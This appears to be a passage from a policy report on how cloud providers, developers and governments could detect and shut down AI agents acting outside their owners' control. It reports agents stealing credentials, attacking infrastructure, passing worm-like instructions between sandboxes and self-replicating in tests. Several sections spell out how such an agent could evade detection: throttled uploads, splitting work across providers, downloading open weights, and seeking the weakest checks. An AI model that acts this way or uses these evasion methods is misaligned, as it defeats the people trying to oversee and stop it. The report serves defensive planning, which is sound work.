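Even a careful operator may struggle to contain an agent, however. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester of GPT-5.6-Cyber who concluded that a standard VM can't hold a current AI agent with strong hacking abilities, because it has too many features to attack, down to the simulated display. This is as much an argument for stripped-down designs such as microVMs as against sandboxing. But every service an operator adds for convenience restores some of the attack surface that the stripped-down design removed.

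Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises a more fundamental problem. Agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. If an instruction can take over an agent and that agent passes it on to the next, the result is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Green suggests that among agents people use at work or at home, the instructions could spread through email, Slack or shared documents instead of a package cache. According to his post, OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though nobody has yet seen this happen outside research.

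An operator can remove the package server from a test, but an agent whose job is to answer email needs access to email. *How we contain Claude across products* describes similar pressure to grant access at Anthropic, which now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, something it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

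Some of the protection therefore has to come from how the model behaves and what its credentials permit. OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI's customers get. This is OpenAI's own early measurement on a single test, and even a hundredfold reduction could still leave failures when a company runs millions of sessions. In July, one agent was enough to find the 14 tokens and post them for everyone else.

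Sandboxing still looks adequate for dangerous tests if the operator minimizes shared services and stops the test at the first sign of trouble. OpenAI did neither. Sandboxing is a much weaker safeguard for agents that work in people's inboxes and company accounts, because they need the same services that could spread an attack.

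## What a cloud provider can see and switch off

A cloud provider can turn off any machine it rents out, but first it has to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI took 55 days to shut its agents out of a package server, even though it was entitled to read everything they wrote. A cloud provider usually has less information, because it isn't supposed to look at its customers' data.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues used privacy policies and six interviews with providers to find out what providers record. Providers already keep identity and payment details, hours of hardware use, and measurements of power and network traffic, which they use for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. They normally can't inspect a customer's code, data or models.

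Providers also log control-plane calls, which are requests to create, change or delete cloud resources. Any of these records could contain signs that an AI system is acting outside its owner's control, but each sign has innocent explanations.

| What the provider sees | Possible sign of trouble | Ordinary use that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, with the device, place and time of each login | A new account with false details, or an old one used from an unfamiliar place | An employee who is travelling, or a new contractor |
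| Payment | Several new accounts on one card, or a sudden jump in the bill | A company that gives each department its own account |
| Hardware rented | GPUs on an account that has never used them | The customer's first AI project |
| Power use | Machines working hard when the owner thinks they are idle | Jobs that run overnight |
| Network volume and addresses | A very large upload, or connections to many unrelated machines | A backup, or a program that indexes websites |
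| Control-plane calls | New credentials, weaker firewall rules, machines in new regions, logging turned off | A software release, or a rehearsal for a power failure |

Records of control-plane calls are probably the most useful of these. An entry typically shows which credential made the request, when, and from which network address, and a program inside a VM can't rewrite the provider's own copy. Creating load balancers, as OpenAI's agents did with stolen credentials in July, normally leaves such a record. But customers' own software makes the same calls all day, often faster than a person could, and so do agents that are doing what their owners want.

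Customers can give false names and addresses, but Heim and colleagues consider billing records of hardware use very hard or impossible to falsify. An agent can't rent a thousand GPUs without the cost appearing on somebody's bill, but if it uses a stolen account, the owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

Network records can help stop a theft of model weights only if someone acts on them quickly. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. An agent that limited itself to 100 megabits per second would need 22 hours, but its traffic would look much like a nightly backup. Knowing what the machine is used for makes a theft easier to spot. Large training runs have little contact with the outside world, so a long upload from a training cluster is far more suspicious than one from a web server.

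### Too many alarms

A provider could train software to recognise suspicious patterns in these records. The closest research is on workload classification, which uses measurements such as power draw and processor activity to infer what kind of job a machine is running. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on one public collection of over 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

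The error rate matters so much because real cases are rare. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 jobs running and that AI systems outside their owners' control are behind 10 of them. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only about 2% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of ordinary jobs. Even 95% is a generous assumption, because identifying a type of model is much easier than identifying who controls it, and there is no large collection of real cases to learn from.

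Combining several signs would reduce false alarms. A login from an unfamiliar device means little on its own, but it means much more if the same account then turns off its logs and rents GPUs for the first time. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking customers to declare what they plan to run, so that the provider can compare its records with their plans. If doubt remains, the easiest check is to phone the customer. The provider should use a number it recorded before the odd activity began, since an intruder may have changed the contact details.

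Closer measurements of each chip would also help, but they can reveal details of the customer's data and won't catch everyone. A customer can disguise a job by changing how it runs, which usually slows it down, or split it between several accounts or providers. Banks have the same problem with criminals who break up one large payment into many small ones. An agent that rented one machine from each of ten providers would look like a small, ordinary customer to all of them.

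### Stopping a workload, step by step

Suppose that a provider and its customer agree that an agent has taken over a VM and has credentials for the customer's cloud account.

Responders would usually start by cutting off the VM's network access. The provider enforces its firewall rules outside the VM, so a program inside can't undo them. The agent can then no longer receive commands from a model elsewhere, send out data or attack other machines. But programs already on the VM keep running, including the model if its weights are there, and so does anything the agent has started on other machines. Some firewalls also let open connections continue after a rule changes, so responders have to close those separately.

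Responders should revoke the agent's credentials within minutes of applying the firewall rules. If the agent has copied the credentials to another machine, it could use them there to create new VMs that the rules don't cover. Revoking them first would be riskier if the agent had only one machine, because failed requests could alert it while it could still connect to other machines and move. Revocation doesn't shut down running VMs, which don't need credentials to keep running. It can also be incomplete. Clouds issue temporary credentials that last for minutes or hours, and some remain valid after responders delete the permanent key behind them. The agent may also have created its own credentials, so responders have to search the control-plane log for every new user and key.

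The provider can now preserve evidence by having the hypervisor pause the VM and save its disk and, where the service supports it, its memory. The memory may contain keys and programs that were never on the disk, but a confidential VM's memory would be unreadable. Resuming the VM restarts everything in it, so investigators should work on the copy and keep it disconnected from any network. If the VM held model weights, the copy needs the same protection as the original.

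Deleting the VM destroys evidence, so responders should wait until the copy is made. Deletion may also achieve very little, because many customers set the control plane to keep a fixed number of machines running, and it replaces any machine that disappears. If the agent has altered the disk image used for replacements, each new machine will contain its changes. Responders have to turn off automatic replacement first, then check the stored images and backups, which survive the deletion. They also have to close the original way in, which OpenAI failed to do when it rebuilt its package server in July.

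Suspending the whole account can stop machines that nobody has found yet, which is useful if the agent is creating them faster than people can trace them. But if the account belongs to a victim, suspension also shuts down the victim's website and may lock the victim's staff out of the logs they need. Suspension doesn't affect accounts the agent has opened under other names or with other providers.

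The provider may also have to isolate a whole cluster, blocking all traffic between that group of machines and everything else. Everything inside keeps running, but other customers' programs there also lose their outside connections. This is the most drastic measure, but it has to come first if the agent controls the cluster's management software. Otherwise the agent could restore its own access as fast as the responders removed it.

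None of these steps stops a model that runs on another company's servers. The VM's network records may show which company that is. The cloud provider should call that company at the start, because the company can refuse to generate more replies for the agent.

### Who holds the switch in a company's own data centre

| | Rented machines | A company's own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch them off | The customer and the provider | The company |
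| Who is on call | The customer's staff, plus the provider's, who at a large cloud work around the clock | Whoever the company employs, which at night may be nobody |
| Who can overrule the operator | The customer's managers, but they don't control the provider | The company's managers |

The main advantage of renting machines is that both the customer and the provider can stop them. If an engineer wants to halt a valuable training run and a manager refuses, the provider can still turn it off. This protection may be weaker than it sounds, because the provider knows much less than the customer about what the machines are doing. In June, OpenAI's own on-call staff knew that agents were scanning the internal network and still let the test continue. A provider that could see only power readings and traffic volumes probably would not have intervened sooner.

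A provider's off switch is also harder for an agent to reach. The provider's staff use credentials and management systems outside the customer's account, so an agent that takes over the account can't lock them out. In a company's own data centre, the operators may log in through the same system that the agent has taken over. At OpenAI, the agents even got credentials for the security monitoring tool.

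The staff of a private data centre can walk up to a machine and unplug it, and no software can prevent that. A cloud customer has to ask the provider to do it. Private data centre staff also know what each machine is for, so they can resolve a false alarm faster than a cloud provider can. A company that runs its own data centre could get some of the benefit of a separate provider by giving someone outside the project the authority to stop it without asking the project's managers. That person would need to be on call and have a login that doesn't depend on the project's systems.

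### Checking who the customer is

A provider that knows who its customers are can contact them more easily and is more likely to spot accounts that shouldn't exist. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme borrowed from banking, in which the US government would require providers to verify the identity of anyone who buys more than a certain amount of computing, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile. Providers could calculate the amount from the chip-hours they already bill for. One attraction is that a provider can cut off remote access at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip.

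Egan and Heim considered the possibility that a customer could be an AI agent, such as a model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power. They argued for checks that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This would be a significant obstacle, at least for models like those of early 2026, which couldn't reliably pass identity checks.

Heim and colleagues' threshold, however, would miss most of the cases that matter for containment. They designed the scheme to find companies that train the most powerful models, and their paper does not cover the computing used to run finished models. The threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was 10^26 operations, which they equate to about 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips running for 90 days. A server with eight H100s would do about one 7,500th as much work in that time, but it might be enough to run a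 copy of a fairly capable model, and an agent whose model runs elsewhere needs no GPUs of its own.

Identity checks are also weak against stolen accounts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used accounts belonging to other people, who could presumably have passed any check. To catch this, a provider has to monitor account activity after sign-up, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

Heim and colleagues go further than customer checks and want providers to act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, with four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and cutting off those who break the rules. They judge that providers could do much of this with their existing tools. Providers already cut off accounts easily and routinely, but if a government ordered every cloud to shut down all copies of a dangerous model, providers couldn't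 find those copies without looking at customers' code or data.

### The proposal of January 2024

The Department of Commerce (2024) tried to turn part of this into law. Its proposed rule would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), providers would also have had to identify the real owner behind each account and report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The rule would have let the department restrict or ban accounts linked to such hacking.

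The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected to the rule on privacy grounds in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider would have to ask Americans for documents too. It would also have to store personal details for long periods and sometimes hand them to the government, which CDT says US law forbids without a subpoena or similar order. These are serious objections to a rule that covers every foreign customer, but they have less force against checks on the few companies that rent GPUs by the thousand, since those companies expect a lot of paperwork anyway.

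The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. The request is fair, since providers can't see the models. But a customer who didn't know their account had been hijacked would sign a false statement in good faith.

Resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on, are another gap because they generally don't track who their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). The proposed requirement would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer checks. Without those checks, a provider that finds a dangerous machine may know only the reseller's name, and suspending the reseller's account could cut off hundreds of unrelated people.

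AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version seems to have appeared since. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis. The other part was an order Trump signed in 2021.

### Customer checks through export controls

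By late 2026, the strictest US requirements on cloud customers came from export controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule from January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires companies that receive certain chips in China to check their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that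 share work as a unified whole count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between buildings.

The rule also partly closes the reseller gap. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), suppliers and operators may have to find out about their customers' customers, but existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. If a foreign data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. Data centres that already serve such companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence.

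The rule may not survive in its current form. The bureau is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The bureau had advised that renting out computing power wasn't subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the bureau can impose every part of the rule without it.

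The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so it doesn't require anyone to look for AI systems outside their owners' control. An agent using an American company's stolen account wouldn't trigger it. Still, better records of who ultimately uses each machine would help responders find the right person to call. The broader schemes of Egan and Heim and of Heim and colleagues appear to remain proposals in the US.

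### Plans for an emergency

Researchers have published several plans for responding to loss of control, and most of their recommendations are for AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and governments. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where AI systems work, what they can affect and what they may do without approval, and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They cite California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report.

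Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven warning signs and a scale from level 0, where there are no signs, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. A provider that can't read its customers' data could see one of the seven signs fairly well, the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Most of the others, such as deception and manipulation, require someone to read what the model writes. An isolated incident in real use is level 2, and a consistent pattern across different deployments is level 3. One provider sees only its own customers, so it could easily mistake its part of a level 3 pattern for an isolated incident. Providers would have to pool their reports to tell the difference, much as they already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud.

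Gruetzemacher makes the most direct demands on computing infrastructure. His framework distinguishes accidents from incidents in which an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. A deliberate adversary would adapt to fixed rules, so for those incidents he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised by people. The mildest include isolating particular systems, the next level includes denying the AI system computing infrastructure, and the most severe extend to shutting down power supplies.

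Cloud providers already set quotas on how many machines an account can run. A quota can slow down an agent that is copying itself, even if nobody has recognised it as an agent. False alarms do little harm, since a legitimate customer who reaches the limit can ask for more. Quotas are least effective against an agent that has taken over a large company's account, where the limits are high.

Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detecting and confirming an incident, which are the hardest parts for a provider. He also lists plans from the research organisation RAND. Two of them, from 2025, focus on preparing institutions and coordinating the many organisations involved. A third analyses global options such as shutting down the internet or using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics over a wide area. Preparing to phone five cloud companies would be much easier than preparing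 for measures like these. According to Heim and colleagues, there are no rules for when a provider should cut off an AI developer, no formal channel between providers and regulators, and no clear division of authority between them. In 2024 the US government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and its existing powers over providers didn't cover risks from domestic developers.

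### Providers with a stake in their customers

A provider may not want to stop a large developer's work, because it would lose rental income and, if it has also invested in the developer, could lose far more. Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and a developer are the same company or close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their examples include Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers, and possibly limits on the closest partnerships.

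A provider that competes with its customer may instead be tempted to exaggerate a safety concern to interrupt the customer's work. Anthropic, for example, rents a whole data centre from xAI, which develops rival models. The customer in such an arrangement could also dismiss a real concern as sabotage. Written shutdown criteria agreed in advance and a quick way to appeal would make both less likely.

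When a company runs its models on its own machines, no outside provider can shut down a dangerous system that the company decides to keep running. Heim and colleagues argue that such companies shouldn't be able to avoid oversight by classing their computing as internal. That rule would cover Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

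## Moving between providers, and the cost of switching off

When a cloud provider shuts down an agent's machine, the agent may be able to carry on at another provider. This depends mostly on who runs the model that produces its commands.

An agent that calls a model hosted by its developer can copy its harness and instructions to another cloud provider in seconds, because these are small files that any cheap machine can handle. But the developer can still cut off every copy by refusing to run the model for them, even if nobody knows where the copies are.

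The developer needs to know which accounts the copies use, and the clouds and gateways that resell its models may have to act too. The harness could also switch to a different model. Many companies host open-weight models, and one of those might be good enough for the agent to continue, though probably less capable than the model it had lost.

Switching off one building wouldn't stop a hosted model either. As Vox points out, Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres.

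If the agent has its own copy of the weights, each provider that hosts a copy has to find it and stop it separately.

### What a copy needs

To run elsewhere, a copy needs the weights, suitable GPUs, money or stolen access to pay for them, and enough time before someone notices.

Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. The weights then take up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. A GPU such as NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of memory. Seven of them hold 987 GB, which is just too little, so the copy needs eight:

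8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

1,128 GB − 1,000 GB = 128 GB left over

The model uses the remaining 128 GB as working memory, mainly to store intermediate results from its conversations. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the number of GPUs needed to four, but would usually make the model somewhat less accurate.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives cloud rental prices for two smaller models. The last row of the table applies the paper's price per H100 to eight GPUs. The resulting estimate is probably too low, because the H100s in the paper had only 80 GB of memory each.

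| Model | Weights | GPUs | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) | Less than 119 GB | One A100 | $1–2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion) | About 119 GB | Two H100s | $5–8 |
| The example (1 trillion) | 1 TB | Eight with 141 GB each | At least $20–32 |

The largest copy would therefore cost at least $480 to $770 a day. A small business would soon notice that on its bill, but a company that spends millions on computing might not.

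Moving the weights takes only 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second.

Weights are much harder to obtain if the developer keeps them secret. An AI system that couldn't copy its weights might try to train a successor on its own output instead. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested this with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The training took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the successor inherited only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models at present.

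An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal the weights to move to another provider. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. If an agent did this while changing providers, the old provider would see no large upload, and the new one would see only a customer downloading a popular model.

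Experts disagree about how easily such a move would escape notice. Hintze thinks the size and cost of a current large model would make covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Security specialists quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and new model servers are routine wherever people run AI. Hintze and the security specialists are probably right about office networks and the largest models, but a 27-billion-parameter model would be much harder to spot on a cloud that rents out GPUs.

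### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on separate skills that a self-replicating system would need, such as passing identity checks, buying computing power and copying itself onto a new machine. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

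AISI cautions that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified and, where possible, use simulated payment services and cloud providers. Outside the tests, a model would also have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and were weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI treats failure on the tests as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can.

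In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined the steps in one test. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy running. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, a model released nine months earlier. But these models copied Qwen's weights, because they had no access to their own. The results show that they can install a model on another machine, but not that either could have escaped from Anthropic.

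In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each copy launched the next. The machines belonged to three small cloud providers, so stopping the whole chain would have required contacting all three.

The test left out several of the hardest steps. The researchers rented the machines, so the agents didn't have to pass identity checks or pay bills. The servers had none of the usual defences, and the agents knew their addresses. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. They also cite AISI's finding that no model tried to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations, whereas the agents in their own test were following instructions.

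Still, relying on the remaining obstacles for long would be unwise. The models in the May test are already several versions old, and smaller models keep improving. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues quote.

### A few large clouds and many small ones

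Besides the three clouds that together have about 61% of the market, there are specialist GPU clouds, resellers, and distributed networks that rent out machines belonging to many owners.

| Where a copy runs | Who can stop it | What could delay them |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The provider | Finding the copy among a huge number of machines |
| Small GPU cloud | The provider | Few staff at night, and possibly no contact with the developer |
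| Capacity from a reseller | The reseller or the cloud behind it | The cloud may not know who the customer is |
| Distributed network | The owner of each machine, or the network's operator if it has one | Owners in many countries, some with machines at home |

Concentration makes coordination much easier. Suppose copies of an AI are running at n providers, and each provider independently has a 95% chance of stopping its copies by a deadline. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^n, which is 77% for 5 providers but only 8% for 50.

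Missing a few copies matters if they can replicate. If responders remove 90% of the copies and the rest keep doubling, the original number is back after about 3.3 doublings, or just over three days at one doubling a day. Daily doubling is a pessimistic assumption, since the copies would have to keep finding GPUs they could use.

Copies of an AI system also wouldn't be spread across providers in proportion to market share. A system trying to survive would have reason to go where the checks are weakest, so control over 90% of the world's GPUs might stop far fewer than 90% of the copies. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from a customer's open application on Modal, a smaller cloud.

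The size of the largest models limits where they can run. A trillion-parameter model needs a server with several expensive GPUs, and relatively few companies rent those out. A 27-billion-parameter model could run on a powerful home computer, where no cloud provider can switch it off. The big providers' control is therefore most useful against the most capable systems, at least while these remain so large.

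Switching off is most useful early on. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable system has started to operate independently but still relies on identifiable computers and networks. He contrasts this with a swarm of unsophisticated agents that have already spread across clouds and home devices. Such a swarm is very hard to eradicate.

Many of the providers would be abroad. Gruetzemacher thinks a widely distributed system would almost certainly cross borders, so no country could deal with it alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. Governments would also have to agree on what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended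 on it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Hospitals, banks and governments rent machines from the same large providers that would have to carry out a shutdown. An accident at AWS suggests how far the effects could spread.

On 20 October 2025, AWS's largest cloud region, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia, had an outage that lasted 15 hours and 32 minutes. According to InfoQ (2025), AWS traced it to a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order of events. The error was in software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and it left programs unable to look up the database's address.

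Other AWS services depended on that database. Customers had trouble starting new virtual machines, and the outage also affected Lambda and Fargate. The failure then spread to the service that distributes traffic between machines, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer.

ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected, and The Pragmatic Engineer adds Signal and Amazon's own shop. According to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, the outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports about the services of 3,500 organisations. Most reports came from the US, the UK and Germany, so a failure in one American state disrupted services in Europe. Because the reports come from the public, they probably miss most of the disruption inside hospitals and offices.

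The outage was bad for customers, but it would have been a poor way to stop an AI system. It mainly prevented new machines from starting, so a copy already running in Virginia might have continued. That copy would have struggled to rent more machines in the region, but it could have tried elsewhere.

A provider could achieve the useful part of this deliberately by refusing to start new GPU machines for a few hours. Existing machines would keep running, and most websites and hospital systems don't use GPUs. This would slow down a copy that was trying to spread, with far less disruption than an outage of the whole region.

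### Shutting down a region on purpose

A planned shutdown could do less damage than the October outage. The provider could warn its customers, keep the most important services running, and turn off only the part of the region where the AI system was. But the shutdown might have to last much longer. In October, AWS took more than 15 hours to restore service even though it was trying to do so as quickly as possible. Responders to an AI incident would have to keep machines off until they were confident that no copies of the system remained.

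The mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response disrupts at most one data centre, while the next can shut down whole cloud regions. He expects few cases in between, because an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. Responders might therefore have to move from a measure that hardly anyone notices to one that affects millions, with little time to decide.

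Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use each class of measure only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would. The October outage helps estimate the damage from the middle class of measures, but only for a disruption of less than a day in one region. He warns that disruption lasting several days could seriously damage supply chains, including those for food and medicine.

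Preparation would reduce the harm caused by a shutdown. A cloud provider is easier to switch off if a hospital that depends on it can work for two days without it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to approve a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and he recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies in advance.

Some customers protect themselves by keeping a second copy of their systems in another region or with another provider. InfoQ reported that people discussed this approach again after the October outage. The second copy reduces the harm of a shutdown, but it can also keep the shutdown from stopping an AI agent. If an agent has taken over an account that automatically moves its work to another region, shutting down the first region may restart the agent in the second. Responders would have to turn off the automatic transfer first.

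### Drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, considers what the US could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of humanity or the US government. It examines an internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools, and finds serious problems with all three. Vermeer told Vox that people often "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

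The internet has no central switch. Large networks could stop exchanging routing information, but the US would need to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Shutting down the root servers of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, looks more feasible, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the US. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also store the addresses it needed.

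Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting everything is impossible on any useful timescale. There are over 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellite and private links would remain. Gruetzemacher accepts that a complete shutdown is very difficult but thinks partial disruption could still help, although the AI system would probably continue to spread.

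Even a successful internet shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running. People would then have to find them without the internet, while banks, emergency services and much of industry struggled to operate.

An electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated in space, and would induce high voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland US with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

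10% × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150

Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The power grid is more vulnerable, so the attack might do more harm to people than to the AI system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate.

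The specialised AI tools are more speculative. One kind would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was using and compete with it for computing power, while another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Either could also escape control. Gruetzemacher thinks a tool that hunts for a rogue AI would probably need as much freedom as its target. He also thinks it would be more useful for removing remaining copies after other measures had stopped the spread.

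Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and joint planning. The paper is a preliminary analysis based on strong assumptions, not a test. Gruetzemacher also concludes that preparation is needed, but he reviewed the paper, so the two conclusions aren't fully independent.

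If authorities know where the AI system is running, Vermeer suggests cutting power to that cluster of data centres, or to the region, instead of using a pulse. Large data centres usually have batteries and generators, so cutting the grid connection may not stop the machines straight away. The operator can turn off the backup power too, and can often shut down only the affected machines so that other customers keep running.
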